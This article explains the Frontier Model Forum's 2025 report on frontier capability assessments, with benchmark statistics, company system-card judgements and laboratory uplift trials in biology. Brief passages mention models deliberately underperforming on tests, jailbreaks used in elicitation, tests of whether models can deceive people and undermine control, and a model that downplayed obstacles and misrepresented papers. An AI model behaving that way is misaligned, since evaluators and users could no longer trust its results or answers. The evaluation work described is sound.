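# The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 Report "Frontier Capability Assessments"

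## What the report is and why it was written

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) is a technical report on how leading AI companies test whether their newest models have dangerous abilities. The Forum, a non-profit funded by those companies, published it on 22 April 2025. A frontier model is one of the most generally capable AI models of its time. In a frontier capability assessment, a company runs a set of tests and analyzes the results to find out whether such a model could enable severe harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. The 27-page report sorts these assessments into three kinds and describes how companies carry out each one and how its results can be misleading. It also discusses when to test and who should act on the results, but it gives no test results for any company.

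### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, according to the dates in the Forum's *Publications*. In June 2026, the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole (2026), named the same six firms as members in *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. He added that the Forum has 501(c)(6) status, the US tax category for trade associations, and a policy against lobbying.

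The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists three mandates: to identify best practices and support standards for the safety and security of frontier AI, to advance the science, and to help government, academia, civil society and industry share information. The work on capability assessments falls under the first. The organisation is small, with operating revenue of $2 million in fiscal 2024 and $3 million in 2025. Its board consists of one executive from each member firm, most of them in policy posts. According to the Forum's *Membership* page, a firm that wants to join must promise at least three years of financial support, publish guidelines for evaluating the risks of its models, and show that its safety reviews could delay or suspend a release.

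The Forum is describing the practice of companies that fund it and sit on its board. It can draw on the people who run the tests, but it is less likely to criticize their work.

### Frontier safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

Companies run these assessments largely because their own policies call for them. In these published policies, called frontier safety frameworks, a company states which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it does if it finds them. Anthropic and OpenAI published the earliest ones in late 2023, and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a primer on them around the same time.

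The central part of a framework is the capability threshold, an ability named in advance that would make the risk intolerable without sufficient safeguards. The Forum's example is a model that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. If tests show that a model lacks this ability, the company can treat its risk in that area as low. If the model has the ability, some frameworks require a listed set of safeguards and security measures. Others require a second assessment, with safeguards in place, to decide whether the company can release the model responsibly.

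*Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks*, which the Frontier Model Forum published two months later, calls this an "if-then" structure. It lets a company prepare for dangers that do not yet exist without adding protections too early or rushing to add them too late. The Forum also separates the judgement of what a model could enable without extra safeguards from the judgement of whether the company may release it or train it further once safeguards are in place. Capability assessments mainly inform the first judgement, and the risk they measure is called pre-mitigation risk.

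Companies set different thresholds for cyberattack capabilities. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*, a February 2026 report from the Frontier Model Forum, collected its members' thresholds. A model would meet Amazon's threshold if it enabled a person with roughly an undergraduate's grasp of offensive operations to find valuable new software flaws and automate their exploitation. It would meet Meta's first threshold if it could automatically break into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish. A study with human volunteers could provide direct evidence about Amazon's threshold but much less about Meta's.

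Frameworks spread after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a framework setting out how it would measure the risks of its models, when a severe risk would count as intolerable, and how it would keep risks below that point. According to the UK government, the signatories also pledged to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below their thresholds. The frameworks were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

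By 22 April 2025 twelve developers had published a framework: the six Forum members and Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver, Nvidia and xAI. At least one of them, Nvidia, was not among the sixteen original signatories of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), though the UK government's page for the commitments records that more organisations joined later. Some signatories were still late at the end of 2025, when METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six without a framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

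### What the Forum wanted the report to do

A dozen companies now had broadly similar policies, but the Frontier Model Forum saw "significant variation" in how they put them into effect. In the post introducing the report, the Forum said it wanted to inform others about current practice and support the development of common standards. It argued that if companies test in similar ways, outsiders know what to expect of them and can compare companies' assurances.

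Safety frameworks do vary between developers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers and found that a company that adopted every leading practice already in use among them would score 54%, three times the median. A typical developer could therefore improve its framework considerably by copying what its competitors already do, and a shared description of practice could help with that.

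The Frontier Model Forum presents the report, which is not itself a standard, as a snapshot of a fast-moving field, drawn mainly from its members' practice. It calls the report "a field-wide perspective" that does not describe any single organisation's methods. The report therefore describes what developers "may" do or what "some developers" do. Readers learn, for instance, that some companies sometimes write down their test plan before they begin, but not which companies or how often. This makes the report useful for understanding the options, but nearly useless for checking whether a given company has used them.

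More than a year later, some of the same companies were still trying to set common rules. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relayed a report by The Information that three of the Forum's founders intended to launch a separate body by early 2027. It would be modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves, and would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, and the authority's enforcement powers remained unclear.

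### Scope, sources and later reports

The assessments described in the report typically examine whether a model could help people develop and deliver chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automate sophisticated cyberattacks, or carry out AI research and development on its own. Some companies use similar methods to test whether a model can deceive people and undermine their control over it.

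The list of risks is deliberately short. The Frontier Model Forum explained in June 2025 that frameworks suit risks where the model adds something that existing tools such as search engines do not, where the harm could reach many people or cost tens of billions of dollars, and where there is a credible path to that harm. The harm might also happen too fast, or be too hard to reverse, for a company to react afterwards. More ordinary failings, such as wrong answers, belong under a company's general risk policies.

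The Forum left out four subjects: how to test whether safeguards work, how to determine a model's alignment (roughly, whether it pursues what its developers intend), how to monitor for harm after release, and how outside organisations should conduct assessments. That leaves the narrow question of what a model could do, for an attacker or by itself, if no safeguards stopped it. A company can answer that question well and still release an unsafe product because its safeguards fail. However, two of the three kinds of assessment can also take safeguards into account.

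Later reports in the Frontier Model Forum's series filled some of these gaps. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* followed on 18 June 2025. *Frontier Mitigations*, published on 30 June, covers safeguards and their known limitations, and *Third-Party Assessments* came out on 4 August. The cyber report of 13 February 2026 was the first to apply the general approach to a single area of risk. By September 2026, the Forum had not published a technical report devoted to alignment or to monitoring after release.

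Much of the material in the 2025 report was already public, and the report's contribution is to combine it into one scheme with common names. The Forum drew on its members' frameworks and on two government guidance documents, the UK AI Security Institute's "Early Lessons from Evaluating Frontier AI Systems" and the US AI Safety Institute's "Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models". It also used Google's paper "Model evaluation for extreme risks", a RAND working paper on testing models' biological knowledge, and recommendations from a California policy group. Two other sources came from METR: a model framework for less advanced developers, and guidelines on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and extra training that testers use to bring out a model's full ability.

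As of August 2026, the web version of the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* differed from the original only in minor details, such as the correction of "web lab skills" to "wet lab skills". The company policies it cites have changed much faster. The 2025 report linked to the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic had already replaced in March 2025. By mid-2026, METR's *Published company policies* showed that Anthropic had reached version 3.4. The report's scheme has changed less. The Forum's 2026 cyber report still defined capability assessments in nearly the same words and recommended one of the three kinds by name.

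### Three kinds of assessment and the order between them

An assessment begins with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, how they might do it, and where an AI model could help them. Companies usually develop it with specialists in the relevant field, drawing on past attacks and forecasts of what models will be able to do. They use the threat model to design evaluations, which are structured tests of a model's ability in a given domain. An evaluation may be a benchmark, a standardised set of questions or tasks that a computer can score quickly. It may also be a long exercise with human experts or volunteers, which costs far more but usually gives stronger evidence about the real world. The company then has to interpret the results, because a score alone does not show how dangerous a model is.

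The Forum distinguishes three ways of getting from test results to a conclusion about risk:

- A relative capability assessment compares a new model with one that the company has already assessed, and infers the new model's risk from the comparison.
- A bottleneck assessment tests whether a model supplies a skill whose absence, in the view of experts, now prevents severe harm.
- A threat simulation assessment imitates a large part of an attack under safe conditions, to measure how much the model helps.

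The Frontier Model Forum arranges capability assessments in a sequence, from those that take little effort and give indirect evidence to those that take more effort and give direct evidence. Suppose a company has trained a small model that scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than an older model it has already judged safe to release without safeguards. The company can normally conclude from this comparison that the small model has not reached the threshold for biological weapons.

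Now suppose the same company trains a new flagship model that outscores every model it has assessed before. The comparison can no longer show that the model is safe, so the company looks at bottlenecks instead. For example, experts may believe that novices fail to make biological weapons because they lack practical laboratory skills. If the model cannot give novices those skills, the obstacle would remain even if the model were widely available, and the company can still judge the pre-mitigation risk to be low.

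If the model can overcome every bottleneck the experts identified, a simulation is appropriate. The company might ask novices to try a harmless imitation of the core steps, some with the model and some without it, and compare their success. The difference is the model's uplift, meaning how much better people do with the model than with other resources, such as the internet. The company can still clear the model if the uplift is small. If it is large, the result helps the company estimate the risk and judge whether its planned safeguards would be enough.

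At each step, a good result can end the inquiry, while a bad one does not prove that the model is dangerous. A bad result means that the company needs better evidence or should add safeguards as a precaution without waiting for more tests. The Forum also allows such precautionary safeguards after a bottleneck assessment. A comparison relies on an earlier model having been judged safe, so the company must at some point have judged a model safe on other grounds.

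The Forum calls this sequence of steps a conceptual framework and notes that real assessments may run different tests in parallel or go back and repeat them. The boundary between bottleneck tests and simulations is blurred, and the choice often depends on how well anyone understands the bottlenecks in a given attack. Results from later steps can also inform earlier ones. For example, a company might run a trial with novices long before the sequence calls for one, to check whether the skill its experts regard as a bottleneck really is one.

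The Forum accepts that "any methodology that rigorously links evidence to safety conclusions may be equally valid". A company could use none of the three kinds of assessment and still be consistent with the report, provided that it tied its observations to a specific threat model and explained how they support its conclusion. This leaves room for better methods in a young science. It also means that an outsider can learn little about the quality of a company's tests from their names, because quality depends on how the company carries out each comparison, skill test or simulation.

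## Comparing models and testing single skills

### Clearing a model by comparison

In a relative capability assessment, a company can clear a new model by showing that it is weaker than one already judged safe without safeguards. It can also show that the new model is about as capable as one judged safe with particular safeguards, and then give the new model similar ones. A model cleared the second way may still be dangerous without safeguards, so the conclusion that it is safe holds only as long as they work.

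In 2026 Anthropic made comparisons of this kind for models that were not its strongest. In the May system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which reports tests of that model, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond Claude Mythos Preview and judged that catastrophic risks remained low "given our current mitigations". A month later, in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic compared that model with the stronger Opus and Mythos models.

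When a company assesses a new model by comparing it with an earlier one, any mistake about the earlier model carries over to the new one. And if the company compares each model only with its predecessor and accepts a slight improvement every time, the tenth model may be far more capable than the one whose safety the company studied closely. The Frontier Model Forum notes that many developers may decide in advance how much improvement or time should trigger a fuller assessment, however safe the model seems.

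### Choosing benchmarks and reading scores

The Frontier Model Forum looks for benchmarks whose scores track broad abilities such as scientific understanding and mathematical reasoning. A company cannot test every dangerous skill, so it relies on the fact that models better at general science tend to be better at specialised tasks too. A benchmark must also leave room for better models to score higher. If two models score 98% and 99%, researchers call the benchmark saturated, because the scores give little information about how much the models differ. Testers also ask the same question in several forms, because a model's answer can depend on the wording.

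Commonly used benchmarks in April 2025 included LAB-Bench, which covers practical tasks in biology research, and WMDP, which covers knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review by the research organisation Epoch AI of eight developers' biological tests, found both benchmarks largely saturated by June 2025. Ho and Berg also doubted that the questions resembled dangerous work. Many WMDP questions read like a science quiz, and one part of LAB-Bench asks models to spot errors that its makers inserted into published laboratory protocols, although an attacker could simply look up the correct protocol.

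A fair comparison requires the same conditions for both models. Testers should prompt them in the same way and check that neither was trained on the answers. Testers also need to find out whether a model scored low because it lacked the ability, refused to answer or deliberately underperformed.

The number of questions matters as well. Suppose, as an invented illustration, that an old model judged safe scores 60% on a benchmark and a new model scores 52%. Treat the questions as independent, and the two scores as separate samples. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance from one set of similar questions to another, is then

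√[(0.60 × 0.40 + 0.52 × 0.48) / *n*],

where *n* is the number of questions. With 200 questions it comes to about 5 points. The gap of 8 points is only 1.6 standard errors, and two equally able models would show a gap at least that large about one time in ten. With 800 questions the standard error falls to about 2.5 points. The same gap is now more than three standard errors, and chance alone would almost never produce it. The longer test gives good evidence that the new model is weaker at questions of this type. Whether such questions have much to do with weapons is a separate matter that no number of them can settle.

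The way a company runs a test can also shift scores by several points. By September 2026, Anthropic had updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of practical problem-solving in virus research. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Claude Opus 5 scored 59% and Claude Mythos 5 scored 56% on the old version. Their order reversed on the new version, where Opus 5 scored 55% and Mythos 5 scored 59%. Anthropic did not regard the differences as meaningful. That is reasonable, but it also means the test cannot rank models this close together.

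Comparisons between companies are harder still, partly because companies choose different tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) gives a partial list of nine public benchmarks that Forum members cite for cyber risk. Seven of the nine are each cited by only one company.

### Where comparison breaks down

A company can accept imprecise scores when a model is far from a capability threshold, because correcting even a large error would not bring it close. Near the threshold, a small rise in a score may reflect progress towards a dangerous ability, and nobody can yet convert benchmark points into risk with much precision. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may prefer to send too many models for further testing, since missing a dangerous ability is worse than running an unnecessary test.

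Comparison also fails when a model gains a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer or reasoning at length, because its scores on older benchmarks might not rise. For example, a model that could interpret video of a failed experiment might help a novice in ways that a written test would not reveal. In such cases the Forum would have specialists consider which obstacles the new ability might remove, even if the model is generally below the frontier. The Forum does not think every new feature calls for this, since basic computer use or the ability to read longer documents may add little to what an attacker can already do.

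### Testing the skill an attacker lacks

Experts choose a bottleneck by studying past attacks for barriers of knowledge, technique or organisation that still hold. Their choice depends on the threat model, since building a weapon takes different skills from stealing one. If an attack requires several skills, the company can clear a model by showing that it fails to supply one of them. The Frontier Model Forum's examples include tests of whether a model can troubleshoot virology experiments, help an attacker avoid detection, or do AI research engineering by itself.

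Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, so a low test score can reflect refusals rather than inability. But even an attacker with few resources may get past refusals with a jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat safety training) or some cheap retraining. The Forum therefore considers it good practice to keep "low-refusal" versions of models solely for testing, sometimes with extra training in the skill of concern.

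These versions can also perform worse than the finished model. For much of its biological testing of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used an earlier version trained without safeguards. It still occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks, and Anthropic suspected that some of this version's scientific weaknesses were worse than the finished model's. The tests may therefore have somewhat understated Mythos 5.1's capabilities.

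Elicitation raises a similar difficulty, because testers could always try one more prompt or tool. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that testers match what the relevant attackers could realistically achieve. A company worried about amateurs would try common jailbreaks and easily available tools, while one worried about a well-resourced group would assume that the group could remove the safety training altogether. Testers should also separate faults that are easy to fix, such as a badly written prompt, from real limits of the model. People often find better techniques soon after a release, so a company can add a safety margin or give its results an expiry date.

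Even so, outsiders can disagree about whether a company tried hard enough. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 had to design RNA sequences from a small set of experimental data. Anthropic allowed the model one million tokens, the units of text it processes, and gave human specialists two to three hours. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* priced the tokens at $50 and estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. It asked Anthropic to show how the score changes with a larger token budget.

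### Expert performance as the cut-off

A company also has to decide what score would mean that the bottleneck has gone. In biology, the Frontier Model Forum suggests a comparison with human experts, especially people with PhDs in fields such as virology. If a novice using the model performs well below an expert on the key tasks, that is evidence that the bottleneck remains. Experts are a convenient comparison because they have the skill that novices lack and can take the same test.

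The Forum states that this approach assumes risk becomes unacceptable only when abilities approach expert level, and that novices well below that level do not pose enough of a threat. There is a good argument for this assumption when an attack has many steps. If an attack has ten independent steps, an expert with a 95% chance of success at each step completes the whole attack about 60% of the time. A novice using a model, with an 80% chance at each step, completes it about 11% of the time.

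The same invented numbers also show a weakness in comparing the novice with experts. If the novice would succeed at each step only half the time without the model, the chance of completing the attack would be about 0.1%. With the model's help, the novice is still well short of an expert, but the chance of success is about a hundred times higher. Whether that increase is tolerable depends on how many people would try and how much damage one success would cause, and a comparison with experts doesn't measure either.

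The assumption looks weakest for cyberattacks, where attempts take little effort and one person can make many of them. In its 2026 cyber report, the Frontier Model Forum left open how to treat help that does little for any one novice but enables many novices together to overwhelm defenders.

The 2025 report raises three further objections to bottleneck assessments:

- **The experts may choose the wrong bottleneck.** If they regard inventing a new biological threat as the main obstacle, a model that fails at invention may still help an attacker in ways that nobody tested.
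- **Better tools may arrive later.** A model that fails a test today could pass the same test with software released next year.
- **Attackers can combine models.** One model may be good at ideas and another at practical details, so that together they overcome an obstacle that defeats each alone.

All three problems can make a dangerous model look safe. A company can repeat its tests to address the problem of tools, and test its model alongside publicly available models to address the problem of combinations. A wrongly chosen bottleneck is harder to guard against because the company's results may not reveal the mistake.

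### The Virology Capabilities Test

An expert cut-off can quickly stop being useful, as the history of the Virology Capabilities Test shows. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio built this benchmark to measure practical troubleshooting in virus research. It has 322 questions, with original photographs and microscope images, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*. The Forum supported its development through the AI Safety Fund, which makes research grants. SecureBio intended the answers not to be available online. In the format it recommends, a model must select every correct statement in a list and no incorrect ones, so guessing adds little to its score.

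Ho and Berg reported that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, while OpenAI's model o3 scored 43.8%. In a post on testing AI in biology, METR wrote that o3 outperformed 94% of these experts in their own specialties. Models began to beat experts on such tests in early 2025, around the time the Forum published its report. A cut-off set at expert performance on this test could no longer provide reassurance about the leading models.

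A score of 43.8% on the test left plenty of room for improvement, so Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was probably mistaken in calling it saturated on the grounds that models exceeded the expert average. A benchmark that fails as a bottleneck assessment can still be useful for comparing models, and developers kept using this one. In November 2026, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gave results on the test's text-only questions and described them as a measure of virology knowledge "rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability".

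Replacing such tests is expensive. METR estimates the cost of the Virology Capabilities Test at $0.4 million and that of LAB-Bench at $2.9 million, and notes that models seem to beat most benchmarks within months. It concludes that benchmarks alone are no longer enough to assess risk. A laboratory trial with novices has since tested what high scores mean in practice.

### Do such tests measure the real risk?

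Ho and Berg argue that a low score on a biological benchmark is reassuring, but a high score is very hard to interpret. Written questions leave out much of what makes the work difficult. Sceptics of AI-assisted bioweapons stress that making them requires manual skills learned only through practice and well-equipped laboratories that are expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. The companies' tests barely addressed either obstacle.

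Ho and Berg did not find these objections decisive, because virologists do not seem to rank manual skill far above the other obstacles and many people already have access to laboratories. They were more critical of how little companies disclosed about their private tests. In one trial, Anthropic's threshold for concern was a fivefold improvement over people who used only the internet. Those people scored 25%, which would put the threshold at 125%, and Anthropic did not state the range of possible scores.

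They concluded that the tests gave no strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make bioweapons, but that nobody could rule it out. They therefore thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution in 2025. Their critique weakens claims that a model is dangerous more than it weakens the case for precautionary safeguards.

### Judging a model that beats the tests

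By September 2026, Anthropic had to rely on a different kind of evidence. Its system card for Mythos 5.1 covers two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known types of chemical or biological weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare specialists a well-resourced team would need to develop new types.

The benchmark results could not rule out that Mythos 5.1 had crossed the CB-1 threshold. The model scored 58% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with an expert average of 22.1%. On two long tasks about acquiring a virus, it scored 81% and 87%, above the 80% that Anthropic had set as notable. Anthropic found it difficult to say with full confidence whether the model had crossed the threshold, so it treated the model as if it had and applied the matching safeguards.

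For CB-2, the bottleneck is the judgement of leading scientists, which is much harder to benchmark. Mythos 5.1 beat the 90th-percentile score of 57 human specialists when predicting how well RNA sequences would perform. Anthropic called its automated tests "necessary but not sufficient" and relied heavily on red teaming, in which experts probe what the model could do for an attacker. They rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biologists' median rating was 2, and nobody gave a 4. Reviewers reported that it rarely produced new ideas, reassured users about real obstacles until challenged, and sometimes misrepresented the findings of published papers. Anthropic concluded that these weaknesses kept the model below the threshold.

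In one exercise, however, teams of biologists used the model to plan how to protect a crop against an imaginary engineered disease, and graders could not reliably tell the plans of generalists from those of teams with specialists in plant disease. In this case, at least, the model seems to have made up for much of the expertise the generalists lacked.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agreed that the model was unlikely to have crossed CB-2, but objected that the judgement depended on the subjective ratings of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons. With so few people, one unusual opinion matters a great deal. Two of the chemists considered the model's help comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and the third scored it 0.

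Anthropic also compared Mythos 5.1 with its predecessor, Mythos 5, and found no significant improvement on the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5 below CB-2. But Anthropic had called its judgement of Mythos 5 "much less clear" than those for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The Forum considers comparisons with a model so close to the threshold the least reliable. Anthropic also relied on other evidence, and it gave both models wider safeguards than it gave weaker models.

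Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, accepted Anthropic's judgement that the next model, Mythos 5.2, was below CB-2 but asked how high a score would have triggered the threshold. In one exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Unless Anthropic says what figure would be too high, readers cannot tell how close 15 days is to the limit. The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 report acknowledged that it gave no detailed guidance on when a capability becomes concerning enough to require new safeguards, and left that question to future work.

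### Bottlenecks in cyberattacks

The Frontier Model Forum's 2026 cyber report applies bottleneck assessments to five tasks: planning an attack, finding a previously unknown software flaw, writing complex malware, gaining wider access inside a computer system, and attacking a well-defended target without human help. Developers should ask whether the model performs these tasks significantly better than other available resources. This standard differs from expert performance, because a model could be much better than existing tools and still be worse than a skilled hacker. The last task is close to a whole attack, so testing it is close to a threat simulation.

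The Forum recommends that companies base their decisions on evidence from several kinds of test, because a single result is unlikely to show whether a model has crossed a threshold. Many cyber tests are "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a practice system to retrieve hidden data. The model receives a clear goal that a real attacker might not have, and it may have seen published solutions during training. Developers also give their models different tools, which makes the results hard to compare.

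The report does not tell companies how to combine the evidence. The Forum says it "remains unclear which precise combination of evidence is needed" to show that a model has reached a threshold. Two companies could follow its advice, get the same results and still reach opposite conclusions about whether their models need more safeguards.

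## Simulating an attack with people or computer networks

After a benchmark or a skill test, a company still has to judge how much the tested ability would matter in a real attack. In a threat simulation assessment, the company does not need to know which skill is the bottleneck, because any useful help from the model should affect how far the simulated attack gets. The Frontier Model Forum considers this kind of assessment the most realistic, but its methods the least settled.

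### Designing a test that is realistic and safe

The design of the simulation depends on who would carry out the attack. If a company worries that its model could help novices, it can run a trial with novices. If it worries that the model could attack by itself, it can place the model in a test network and see whether the model finds and exploits unknown flaws without human guidance.

In either case, the simulation should match a real attacker's tools, expertise and constraints. Legal and safety concerns limit how realistic the simulation can be, so a company uses substitutes. It might replace a dangerous virus with a harmless one, or a real corporate network with a sandbox (an isolated computer environment).

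Tests with people also need a control group, because some novices will succeed with the internet alone. The Forum recommends recruiting enough participants, assigning them to groups at random and, where possible, not telling assessors which participants had access to the model.

Even a careful trial removes obstacles that an attacker would face, since the organisers provide a laboratory, materials and a clear goal. This probably raises the success rates of both groups. It distorts the comparison between them less, unless the model would also have helped overcome the removed obstacles, such as obtaining equipment.

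### From uplift to an estimate of risk

To decide whether a measured uplift is small enough to tolerate, a company has to translate it into risk, and in April 2025 the Frontier Model Forum saw no consensus on how to do so. One approach combines the measured success rate with estimates of how many people could attack and how many would try:

expected successful attacks per year = *N* × *a* × *s*,

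where *N* is the number of people in a position to attack, *a* is the share who try in a given year, and *s* is their chance of success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *N* is 1,000, *a* is 1% and *s* is 0.1%. The result is 0.01, or one success per century. If a model triples *s*, the expected rate becomes one success every 33 years.

A trial provides evidence only about *s*. A model might also raise *a* by making an attack seem feasible to people who would otherwise never have tried, and researchers cannot measure that with volunteers they pay to try. The Forum also suggests asking experts and forecasters how a given result would change their estimate of the danger.

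### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. The non-profit Active Site ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. None of the 153 participants had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main laboratory methods. The organisers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

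For eight weeks, participants worked four hours a day in a real laboratory. They received safety training and a short course on using AI, but no scientific instruction. They knew the goal of each task but had to work out the method themselves. The five tasks were pipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA measurement. The middle three formed the core sequence, which resembles how a laboratory builds a virus from its genetic code. The trial used a virus that does not cause disease.

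The Frontier Model Forum paid for part of the trial, alongside the Packard Foundation and Sentinel Bio, which works on pandemic prevention. Hong and colleagues consulted their funders on parts of the design but gave them no authority over it. The Forum also held one seat on the advisory board that had to authorise publication, so an industry body had a say in whether results that might embarrass its members were published. However, the researchers registered their main outcome in advance, and the people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

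Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%. That gap fell just short of statistical significance. It was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, but Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks, so chance may explain it.

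After seeing the results, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a modest hindrance, no effect and more than a doubling. Other results suggested some benefit. The AI group succeeded in cell culture about six days sooner and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

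### Too few successes to detect a modest effect

The planners had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. With 75 people in each group, that would mean about 14 and 30 successes, and the trial would have had a 90% chance of detecting the difference. But only nine people across the two groups succeeded.

A trial's chance of detecting a real effect is called its power, and it falls sharply when successes are rare. Suppose AI doubled the odds of success. The internet group's success rate was 6.6%, which is odds of about 0.071 (0.066 / 0.934). Doubling those odds to about 0.141 would raise the success rate to about 12.4% (0.141 / 1.141). A group of 77 would average nine or ten successes at that rate. But with five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed thirteen to pass the researchers' significance test. Hong and colleagues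 put the trial's power at about 36% for detecting a doubling of the odds and 73% for a tripling.

The result is strong evidence against the large effect the planners expected, but only weak evidence against a modest one. The 95% interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the internet group's true rate was 6.6%, the upper end would put the AI group's rate at about 17%, still far below 40%. The Frontier Model Forum warned in 2025 that a negative result may reflect a small sample or a poor design, and that a model could still be dangerous in a slightly different scenario. The trial left out acquiring materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues advise against using it to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

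*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) had the opposite problem. In this pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, ten employees without laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. On the first attempt, three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model finished, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. After a second attempt, the totals were four with o1 and three with only the internet. Staff helped anyone who got stuck, and so many people finished without AI that the study could not have shown much uplift. A useful task has to be hard enough that most of the control group fails, but not so hard that nearly everyone with AI fails too.

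Romero-Severson and colleagues doubt that such trials can ever be large enough for conventional significance tests. They would rather record where people go wrong. While preparing the pilot, for example, they noticed that a version of ChatGPT with video kept telling people to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. They propose turning these failures into benchmarks that companies could run on every new model.

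### Why benchmark scores did not carry over to the laboratory

Some of the models in the Active Site trial had already outscored experts on written tests such as the Virology Capabilities Test. The trial's result may have been weak because novices cannot use the information a model provides. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on this. Its 57 novices used a similar generation of models but worked on computer-based tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones.

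With AI, novices' average accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, a little over threefold. Zhang and colleagues report a 4.16-fold improvement (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this is an odds ratio. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four question sets that had an expert comparison.

Novices could get a lot of help from these models, at least on computer-based tasks, but they did not use the models' full ability. On LAB-Bench, a biology research benchmark, the best model scored 60.5% alone, while novices using AI scored 42.2%. AI did not help on one set of tasks, perhaps because participants had received the key scientific paper at the start, which left the models with less to add.

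Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. Two in five participants with access to AI never uploaded an image, although a photograph could have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment. But participants who used AI more did no better at cell culture, so low use alone does not explain the trial's result.

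In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) analysed the participants' conversations and found that the models also made frequent errors, including recommending the wrong materials. They concluded that a lack of hands-on skill was not the only barrier, and that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. Better models may do little to improve a novice's hands-on skill, but they can remove the errors in the advice, so the trial's 2025 result is a poor guide to models released a year later.

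### What forecasters expected

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict, before the results were known, how many novices would complete the core tasks. The 77 included 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table gives median forecasts.

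| | Internet alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts fell between the other two groups. Virologists, who know the work best, overestimated novices the most. Bottleneck assessments may have the same problem, because companies rely on specialists to say what beginners find difficult, but 17 people are too few to be sure.

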